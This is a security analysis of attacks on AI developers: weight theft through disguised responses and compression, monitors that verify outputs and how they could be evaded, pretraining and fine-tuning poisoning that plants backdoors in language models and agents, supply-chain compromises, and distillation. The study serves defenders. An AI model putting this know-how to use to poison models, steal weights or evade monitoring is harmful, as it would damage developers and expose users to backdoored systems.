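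Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would affect the theft of a model like GPT-4. In their scenario, the model has 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes. The attacker has taken over the server, can read the unencrypted weights and controls up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts, but can't carry out a disk and has to disguise the weights as ordinary responses. The defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day.

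| What users receive | Stolen data leaving each day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.6 gigabytes | 6,000 days | 188 days | Rises from 0.2% to 83% |
| Text and one image a day | 31 gigabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days | Rises from 89% to 99.6% |

These figures come from the paper's formula and its traffic estimates. The reduction from months to days applies to a service that sends images. If a service sends only text, a thief would still need about six months to copy the weights, even with extreme compression. The 32-fold figure is also optimistic for the thief, because the smaller model had already lost eight points at 28-fold compression.

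The daily chance of detection has a large effect on the results. At 0.1%, a defender would take nearly three years on average to notice an intruder on one of its most sensitive servers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include the possibility that greater activity increases the chance of detection. It also omits the computing work of compressing the weights on the compromised server, which the defender might notice.

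The researchers tried three defences that alter the weights. Training a small model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, failed in principle because an attacker can work out a common arrangement. The researchers had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden code that records when and where the developer made each copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but the developer can use it to identify which copy leaked, much as investigators can use the composition of seized nuclear material to help trace its source.

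### Checking that responses contain only responses

Upload limits can't distinguish a customer's answer from one altered to carry stolen data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect the alteration. Like Brown and colleagues, they assume the attacker already controls a server running the model and tries to smuggle the weights out in its responses.

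Their defence relies on a model's output being largely reproducible. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence each time. A separate server with the same model, request and seed can therefore work out which tokens the original server should have picked, and detect an altered response because it will contain tokens that don't fit.

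The match is never perfect, because chips and software introduce tiny rounding differences that occasionally change the choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues measure how likely each token is, given these differences, and flag responses that deviate too far. An attacker can avoid detection only by keeping any changes within the small range of normal variation. The check also takes less computing time than generating the response again, because a model can process a finished text in one pass, typically three to ten times as fast as it writes one.

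The paper tests the method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, the method reduced the data an attacker could smuggle out to under 0.5% of the traffic, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of contributions. A developer would need to know which is correct, because the first means 10,000 false alarms per million items checked and the second means 100.

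Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model that would take about one day to steal without the check and more than 200 days with it. They give the traffic as 1,000 gigabits a day, but the one-day figure holds only if they mean gigabytes. The one-day figure also depends on the thief being able to fill all of the traffic with stolen data, so it is close to a worst case.

Compression cancels out part of this gain. If the thief first shrinks the file 16-fold, copying it takes 12.5 days instead of 200. Staff would still have much longer to respond than the 90 minutes a compressed copy would take without the check. But 200 days is about as long as the higher estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, and a thief who finished in 12.5 days would still have most of that head start.

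The defence depends on the attacker not controlling the server that checks responses, so Rinberg and colleagues propose running the checks on separate hardware and software. It also covers only data that leaves in the model's responses, so it can't stop an attacker who sends the file through an unmonitored connection or reads it from a backup. The researchers aim the method at slow, covert theft and expect attempts to move a lot of data quickly to be easier to detect by other means. But they warn that a thief who takes a small piece from each of many servers at once could finish before anyone can intervene.

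Neither study estimates how often attackers reach the weights. Their numbers apply to the last step of a theft, so the assessor has to multiply them by the chance of completing the earlier steps. In the earlier example, an ordinary outsider had a 2% chance of reaching the file and a 50% chance of then getting it out. If upload limits and output checks cut the chance of getting it out to 5%, the chance of a successful theft falls from 1% to 0.1%.

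Attackers sometimes reach the servers that run models. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in open-source software to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). The company used confidential computing, but the attacker's code ran inside the protected environment and could have observed users' requests as the server processed them. NEAR AI reported that account details for about 100 users were exposed, among other data. The Block's article does not mention any theft of weights.

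Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the host and the operator, so the NEAR AI breach doesn't refute their view. The breach does suggest that a developer should limit outgoing data even if its chips encrypt the weights while they are in use.

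### The hardware needed to run a stolen model

A thief needs suitable computers to use stolen weights, just as someone who steals plutonium needs skill and equipment to make a weapon from it. The invented developer's model needs at least 1 terabyte of fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, can just hold it. With ordinary four-fold compression, the model would fit on two such chips, though it would need some extra memory to process requests. The stronger compression that Brown and colleagues studied doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the thief has to restore the file to full size before using it.

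The demand for stolen access suggests that computing costs are an obstacle for criminals. Symantec pointed out that someone always has to pay to run a model, and that hijackers make their victims pay. A thief with stolen weights could do the same by hijacking chips that someone else is renting. The cost justifies a somewhat lower harm rating for misuse by poor recipients of a published copy, but not by a state or large company that already owns a data centre.

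### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) recounts that Meta had offered the weights only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. In March 2023 a user of the web forum 4chan made that restriction ineffective by posting a link from which anyone could download two of the models.

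In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The leak shows the danger of letting customers hold the weights, and that people will pass around compressed copies if they work well enough.

These are presumably the cases behind RAND's 2024 count of one, arguably two. Neither seems to have required a break-in, because copies had already gone to people outside the company. That is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. In autumn 2026, Alper still reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of malicious actors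 stealing weights were known.

The closest later case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), it confirmed on 9 November that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Greig reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. A separate breach through a cloud provider on 24 October also affected customers' data.

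Fireworks has not said whose models the attackers reached. It specialises in open models, so the files may have been customers' modified versions of models that anyone could download. Incomplete weights may also be of little use. The breach is therefore weak evidence that criminals can steal a leading developer's model, but good evidence that a supplier can expose weights along with the data and keys it holds.

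David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. Thirty-four days after discovering the breach, the company added datasets and incomplete weights to the list of affected material. An early statement that there is no evidence of theft may mean only that the investigation is unfinished.

### What an absence of known thefts can show

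The value of a clean record depends on how often a theft would become known. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% estimate that a state has secretly stolen a leading model's weights. If such a theft would become public 20% of the time, the absence of any public case lowers the estimate to:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 26%

If a theft would become public 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 4%. The evidence is identical in both cases, so the assessor has to decide which assumption is more realistic for each type of attacker.

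A hobbyist or activist would probably post the weights online, and criminals would have to reveal the theft to some extent to sell them or demand a ransom. The lack of such cases is fairly good evidence that these groups have rarely succeeded against leading developers. State attacks rarely become public, as RAND's national security experts noted, and the developer may never notice the copying. The lack of known cases should therefore lower the ratings for hobbyists, activists and criminals more than the rating for states.

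The past rate of theft also reflects past attackers and past models. As models become more useful to intelligence services and armies, states may be willing to spend more on stealing them, while better AI tools let weaker attackers attempt more. An assessor who assumes the past rate will continue would miss both changes.

Better reporting would make the absence of reported thefts more informative. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance. Alper reports that Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to reach their weights. Data on failed attempts would be especially useful, because assessors could use it to estimate how often attackers try and how far they get before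 someone stops them.

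## Attacks on the training pipeline

Limits on outgoing data slow a thief but do little against someone tampering with training, who only needs to get a small amount of text or code in. RAND's 2024 list of attack vectors omits such tampering, so an assessor has to rate it from other evidence. The table follows the invented developer's model through the pipeline and gives rough capability ratings.

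| Stage | Who can interfere | Capability needed | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who can publish pages that the developer collects | Possibly OC1 for a simple backdoor, more to damage the whole model | Hidden behaviour in every copy of the model |
| Software packages | Package maintainers and anyone who takes over their accounts or release systems | Mostly OC2 or OC3 | Stolen passwords and keys, which can lead to theft or sabotage |
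| Training jobs | Engineers, administrators, the cloud host, AI agents with credentials | Little hacking skill for insiders; outsiders have to break in first | A ruined or altered model |
| Fine-tuning | Staff and contractors who write or rate examples | Little beyond the job itself | Refusals that disappear on cue |
| Storage and release | Administrators, holders of signing keys, sites that pass on open models | OC1 or OC2 to alter an open model, more to replace the developer's own file | An altered model in users' hands |

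### Data collection: how much poison an attacker needs

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a huge amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison models of different sizes. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more data for larger models. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

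The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and all the models with 250 or more poisoned documents showed increases above 200. In a smaller experiment with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen again mattered far more than their share of the data.

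The two ways of measuring poison imply very different attackers. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table assumes that an attacker has an AI model write them at $3 per million output tokens, the price of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. It also assumes that the invented developer trains on 10 trillion tokens.

| Training data | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Cost of writing a 0.1% share |
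|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 | $36 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 | $780 |
| 10 trillion tokens (invented developer) | 0.000004% | 6 million | $30,000 |

Writing 250 documents would cost little more than a dollar. If that is enough, an OC1 attacker can afford the attack, and training on more data gives the developer no protection. More data may help the attacker, because collecting from more sources gives outsiders more places to plant the same 250 documents. If the attacker needs 0.1% of the data, or six million documents, writing them would cost more than an OC2 budget, and placing them where the developer will collect them would be harder than writing them.

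An attacker may still be able to poison a large share of the training data if much of it comes from one public source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

Whether the count or the percentage matters also depends on the harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines damage to the model's general quality instead of a hidden behaviour. It measures how much perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of the training tokens is corrupt, and finds that the relative increase roughly follows:

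damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are fitted to the results. If the attacker's contribution stays the same while the developer doubles its data, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2^a. This is approximate, because C and a change with model size and the stage of training. Still, it suggests that an attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything needs far more text than one who wants to plant a backdoor.

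These figures count only documents that reach the training set. Developers discard duplicates and low-quality pages, but Souly and colleagues bypassed this filtering by inserting the poisoned documents directly. If only one posted document in a hundred survived collection and filtering, an attacker would have to post 25,000 to get 250 into the training set. That is still far fewer than six million, but it would take more work than posting 250 and give the developer more chances to notice a pattern.

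### From gibberish to commands

The harm in the 2025 experiments was low, since a model that produces gibberish on cue is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the post-training that turns a model into a product, and the earlier studies they cite were inconclusive. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German.

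Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, so the same backdoor might steal files at first and delete them later.

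The table gives the results when poison made up 0.1% of the initial training data. Each figure is the share of test requests for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

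Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's score was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. This trigger is more worrying than a rare string because the company's own computers might supply it during normal work, whereas an attacker has to put a rare string somewhere the agent will read it. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, so a filter that looks for imitation chat transcripts would not catch it.

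Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works overstates how reliable it is on a single attempt. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. Even that rate is serious for an agent that may encounter the trigger many times a day.

All three models were trained on the same amount of data, so the study doesn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data. At the lowest poison rate, 0.0005%, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. That rate is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. The result is consistent with a small fixed number of documents being enough for occasional success, but a 92.7% success rate took 200 times as much poison.

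The agents were also weak. The largest produced exactly the expected command on only about 12% of ordinary test tasks, with or without poison. The attack's success rate rose with model size, which is a good reason to worry about larger models, but results from models this small can't be used to estimate the rate for a leading commercial agent. The harm would also depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that can't contact unknown web addresses can't download the attacker's script, even if the backdoor works.

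### Software packages: attacks that reached AI developers

A software package usually runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. If a training job at the hypothetical developer can read the training data and write the weights, a malicious package loaded by that job can probably do the same. An attacker could get this access by compromising an outside project that the developer trusts, without breaking into the developer's own systems.

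In March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM is open-source software that programmers use to connect applications to language models. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that didn't belong to the company. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor, an AI hiring company, was among those that later dealt with a related incident.

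LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it also warns that anyone who installed the software during a period of more than five hours may be affected. Until someone explains the difference, users should check the longer period. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies, so it didn't automatically fetch new ones.

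A larger attack followed on 11 May. Within six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that one of these packages was downloaded more than 12.7 million times a week, and that the attack spread to Mistral AI and dozens of other maintainers within hours. A later LiteLLM notice, also titled *Security Update* (2026), lists a version of Mistral's Python package among the malicious releases. Anyone who used that version to connect to Mistral's models could have run the attackers' code.

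OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could use. The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced the certificates, so everyone with its Mac apps had to update them. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered its software. OpenAI published the statement two days after the attack, so later findings could have changed these conclusions.

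OpenAI had been introducing a rule that blocks packages until they have been public for a minimum time, but the two devices didn't have it yet. A one-day wait would also have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. Such a rule works only if someone else discovers the problem during the wait, and it can delay urgent security fixes.

These attacks are good evidence that criminals can get code onto an AI developer's computers without choosing that developer as a target. A threat model that lists only attackers with a particular interest in the invented developer would omit these criminals. But none of these accounts describes altered training data or weights, so they support a higher likelihood estimate for the first step of an attack, not for a sabotaged model.

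### Training jobs and fine-tuning

Anyone who can change training jobs, including an outsider with stolen credentials, can directly alter the data, the code or the saved checkpoints, without having to plant a web page and hope that a crawler collects it. Changing a model without visibly breaking it still takes some knowledge of machine learning.

A subtle change to a training run can cost the developer more than a crash. For example, if a run costs $1 million a day and the developer saves a checkpoint every day, an attacker who shuts down the machines destroys up to a day's work, and the developer also loses the time it takes to restart. If the attacker instead quietly alters the data on day 10 and nobody notices until day 70, the developer may have to discard $60 million of training. Without a checkpoint from before the change, it may have to restart from the beginning. Keeping old checkpoints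 makes it easier to recover from sabotage, but it also gives thieves more files to copy.

Fewer people can tamper with fine-tuning data than with the public web, but each has more influence. Developers often get examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate or bribe one of them. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is than on poisoning the public web.

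Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the backdoor's success. The results were much the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public interface. They also cite work by Wan and others in which as few as 100 poisoned examples taught a model to treat chosen phrases negatively. A contractor who writes 50 examples a day could supply 100 in two days.

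Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so tampering near the end of the pipeline may persist better than tampering near the start. Developers should therefore check the final data sets most carefully. These are relatively small, so staff can read a sample of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, whereas manual review of 10 trillion tokens of web text would be hopeless.

### Storage and release

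An attacker can tamper with the weights file after training. Someone with administrator rights could replace the hypothetical developer's weights before the endpoint's servers load them. Anyone can alter a copy of an open-weight model, but an attacker then has to persuade people to use it.

According to Help Net Security, ProjectDiscovery made a backdoored copy of an Alibaba model using only a public data set and one rented GPU. The copy leaked a project's credentials when triggered in OpenAI's coding tool. The modest equipment suggests that an OC1 or OC2 attacker could afford the tampering itself, although ProjectDiscovery's staff may have more skill than an amateur.

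Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed BadEngram, an attack that altered only about 0.02% of a model's weights in a controlled experiment. It targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. Both projects are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what is technically possible but not how many altered models are in circulation.

Opening a model file can also compromise the computer. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, and loading a Pickle file can run any code its creator included, regardless of how the model itself behaves. Researchers at the security company F5 warn that a file may be unsafe even if the site hosting it has scanned it.

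### Why testing can miss a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If one request in a million to the invented developer's model contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of including it. With a million users each sending ten requests a day, the model would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

Scores on normal tasks don't reveal the poisoning either. In the 2026 experiments, the general ability scores of poisoned and clean models differed by less than one percentage point on average after initial training. The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on one set of ordinary prompts, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the attack tests. Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor hardly appeared before post-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the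 format in which agents receive requests. A developer that tested its model only before post-training would have seen little sign of the backdoor, even if it had known the trigger.

Testers can't easily find a rare trigger by trying similar phrases. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases close to the trigger in their fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly behaved normally. A trigger that occurs naturally is easier to find by chance, but only in the right setting. For example, testers have a better chance of finding a file-path trigger if they run an agent on realistic copies of the victim's computers than if they use standard exercises.

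### What signatures and provenance records prove

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signatures for open-weight models because tests can show how a file behaves but can't identify it. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with a particular key signed it. A provenance record adds information about the source code and build system that produced the file. Changing even 0.02% of a signed model's weights would make the file fail the signature check, just as replacing the whole model would.

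The group that attacked LiteLLM uploaded its packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process. Users could have rejected those packages by requiring a valid provenance record from that process. The same check would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attackers got their code into TanStack's official release process, which then published the malicious packages with genuine records. Snyk describes this as the first documented case of a malicious package on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, with valid provenance under SLSA, a standard for such records.

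Endor Labs' *Shai Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* traces the failure to a setting that trusted TanStack's whole code repository instead of one protected branch and release procedure. The records correctly identified where the packages came from but couldn't establish that everyone who had influenced the process was honest.

| Tampering | Would a signature or provenance check catch it? |
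|---|---|
| Someone alters a published model and uploads a copy | Yes, if users check it against the original developer's signature |
| Someone steals a maintainer's account and uploads a package | Yes, if users require a record from the official release process |
| Someone hijacks the official release process | Usually not |
| Someone steals a signing key | Not until the owner discovers the theft and cancels the key |
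| Someone poisons the data before the developer signs the model | No |

OpenAI replaced its certificates because an attacker with a stolen key could have made a fake app look like the company's own. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this, and worked with the companies that run the app platforms to block new approvals under the old certificates.

Poisoned data is the hardest case. The hypothetical developer can record a checksum for every page it collects and later prove that nobody altered its copy, but the checksum will still match if the page was already poisoned when the developer collected it. Users of an open model later face the same difficulty, because most developers don't publish their training data. With a valid signature, users can confirm that they have the developer's model, but they still have to decide how far to trust the developer's training process.

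### Stealing the know-how

The pipeline also contains methods worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include better ways to clean data, more efficient training methods and cheaper ways to run finished models. Research they cite found that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

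Most of the study's 44 attack vectors also apply to weights. Six are new, and most involve people: former employees, surveillance inside and outside the building, looking over someone's shoulder, and coaxing information out of staff in conversation. The sixth is data poisoning that makes a model collect insights and leak them when triggered. Hu and colleagues' experiments make this more plausible, because an agent that runs an attacker's script could copy any files it can read.

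Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it takes up little data and many people need it. At 1 megabit a second, the hypothetical developer's weights would take 93 days to copy, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take less than a tenth of a second. The developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Someone may share an idea at a party without meaning harm, in a conversation that no log will record.

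The study's main answer is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their work requires. This limits what one spy or careless employee can reveal, but it also slows research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which insights are worth protecting even if research slows.

The value of a stolen method depends heavily on who gets it. Weights give a thief with suitable hardware a working model at once, but a training method is useless without computing power, data and skilled engineers. If a method makes training g times as efficient, its value to the thief is roughly:

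extra training = (g − 1) × the thief's own training budget

A method that doubles training efficiency is worth $1 billion of extra training to a company that spends $1 billion, and $1,000 to a hobbyist who spends $1,000. The gap is smaller for techniques that improve a finished model, because a small group can apply them to an open-weight model without paying for a full training run. A thief who can't use a method may sell it to someone who can, so the threat model has to include likely buyers.

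RAND's researchers use the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how better methods can make up for a shortage of computing power, but the case is better evidence that good methods multiply the effect of large resources than that they replace them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited in the same study put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

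A stolen method can keep its value longer than a stolen model because the thief can use it in several generations of models, but it can lose that value suddenly if another researcher discovers and publishes it. At the historical rate of progress, a method that doubles efficiency is worth about eight months of ordinary improvement. An assessor might reasonably rate the theft of such a method as high harm if a rival state with large data centres would probably receive it, and as low harm if the thief is an amateur with no buyer, even though the amateur may find the method easier to steal than the weights.

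## Attacks through the serving endpoint

An outsider who can't reach a developer's weights or research notes can still buy an account. Some attackers use the endpoint as offered and make something harmful from its answers. Others attack the servers behind it or take over someone else's account. The table gives rough ratings for the hypothetical developer.

| Attack | Starting access | Capability needed | Harm if it succeeds |
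|---|---|---|---|
| Working out weights from answers | Paid account that returns token probabilities | Specialist mathematics and a small budget | Low, because the known method yields only one layer |
| Distillation | Many accounts, or transcripts from a reseller | About OC2 to OC4, plus hardware for training | High for the developer's lead, less certain for the public |
| Misuse through an ordinary account | One account | OC1 upwards | Low to very high, depending on the user and the safeguards |
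| Exploiting a flaw in the serving software | Any account, sometimes none | OC1 or OC2 for a known flaw without a patch installed, usually OC3 for a new one | Very high if it exposes the weights |
| Using a stolen key | None | OC1 or OC2 | Mostly money, but more if the thief uses the model for attacks |
| Reading another customer's data | One account | Little, if a bug does the work | Moderate to high |
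| Denial of service | Any account, sometimes none | OC1 or OC2 | Low for an hour, higher for a week |

### Working out weights from a model's answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could recover part of a commercial model's weights. They extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total.

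A language model finishes its work on each token by turning a list of h numbers, which summarise the text so far, into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a matrix W with l rows and h columns:

scores = W × summary

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. Each prompt therefore produces 32,000 scores, but the scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for many random prompts can count how many of the lists are independent. The count rises with each prompt until it reaches h, then stops. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, it stopped at 2,048, which is the correct value of h.

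An attacker can also use the same data to recover the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. A standard matrix decomposition gives W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores alone in a model of this type.

No commercial service the researchers knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, the researchers could recover four scores per request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's, would therefore require 25,000 requests for every prompt. The attack on Babbage took fewer than 40 million requests but cost only $12, because each request was short. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only h, for $200 and $800.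 They estimated that extracting the whole layer would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do it.

The layer is a small part of a large model, about 262 million of 65 billion weights (0.4%) in the LLaMA example. A thief can't run the model with this layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. But the layer does reveal the model's width, which hints at its total size.

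The attack no longer works as published, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers had proposed is to refuse requests that use both features at once, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Such changes also hurt customers who use these features for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

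Later work has not got much further into the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and concludes that the obstacle is the limited information in the outputs, rather than a technique researchers have missed. That is a good reason to keep the harm rating low for attackers who see only outputs. We can infer little from it about an attacker on the same server, who may be able to learn more from timing or memory use.

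### How distillation differs from copying weights

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in stealing a model: fidelity, which requires a copy that gives the same answer as the original to every input, and accuracy, which requires only a model that does equally well on some set of tasks. An attacker who steals the weights file achieves both. Attackers use distillation to get accuracy, and usually achieve only part of it.

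To distil a model, an attacker sends it many tasks, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce similar answers. The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before the final answer. A trace shows the second model how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Developers therefore tend to hide traces or show customers only a summary.

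Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is an attack when someone distills a model without its developer's consent.

A distiller needs training hardware, while a thief with the weights needs only enough hardware to run them. The distiller also has to collect new answers to keep up with new models, since each set of answers reflects the model that produced it. This gives the developer repeated chances to notice the collection. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning the accounts stops further collection, but the distiller keeps the answers already saved.

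Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation. The answers an attacker collects are genuine responses to a customer, so they pass any check that compares a response with what the model should have written. The developer has to look instead for unusual patterns in what people ask.

### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models.

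| Accused company | Who reported it | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
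| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Z.AI | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Moonshot AI, in part | OpenAI, September | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | More than 4,000 |

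Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In the ten-day Moonshot case, almost 300,000 requests came through 5,380 accounts, about five or six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so a per-account limit wouldn't have caught them.

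A company may not need an account to obtain a model's outputs. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. A threat model that lists only the developer's direct customers would omit SenseTime.

OpenAI's case was much smaller, but the target was more sensitive. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated its models into reproducing encrypted reasoning. They didn't break the encryption or get into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

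### What outsiders can't verify

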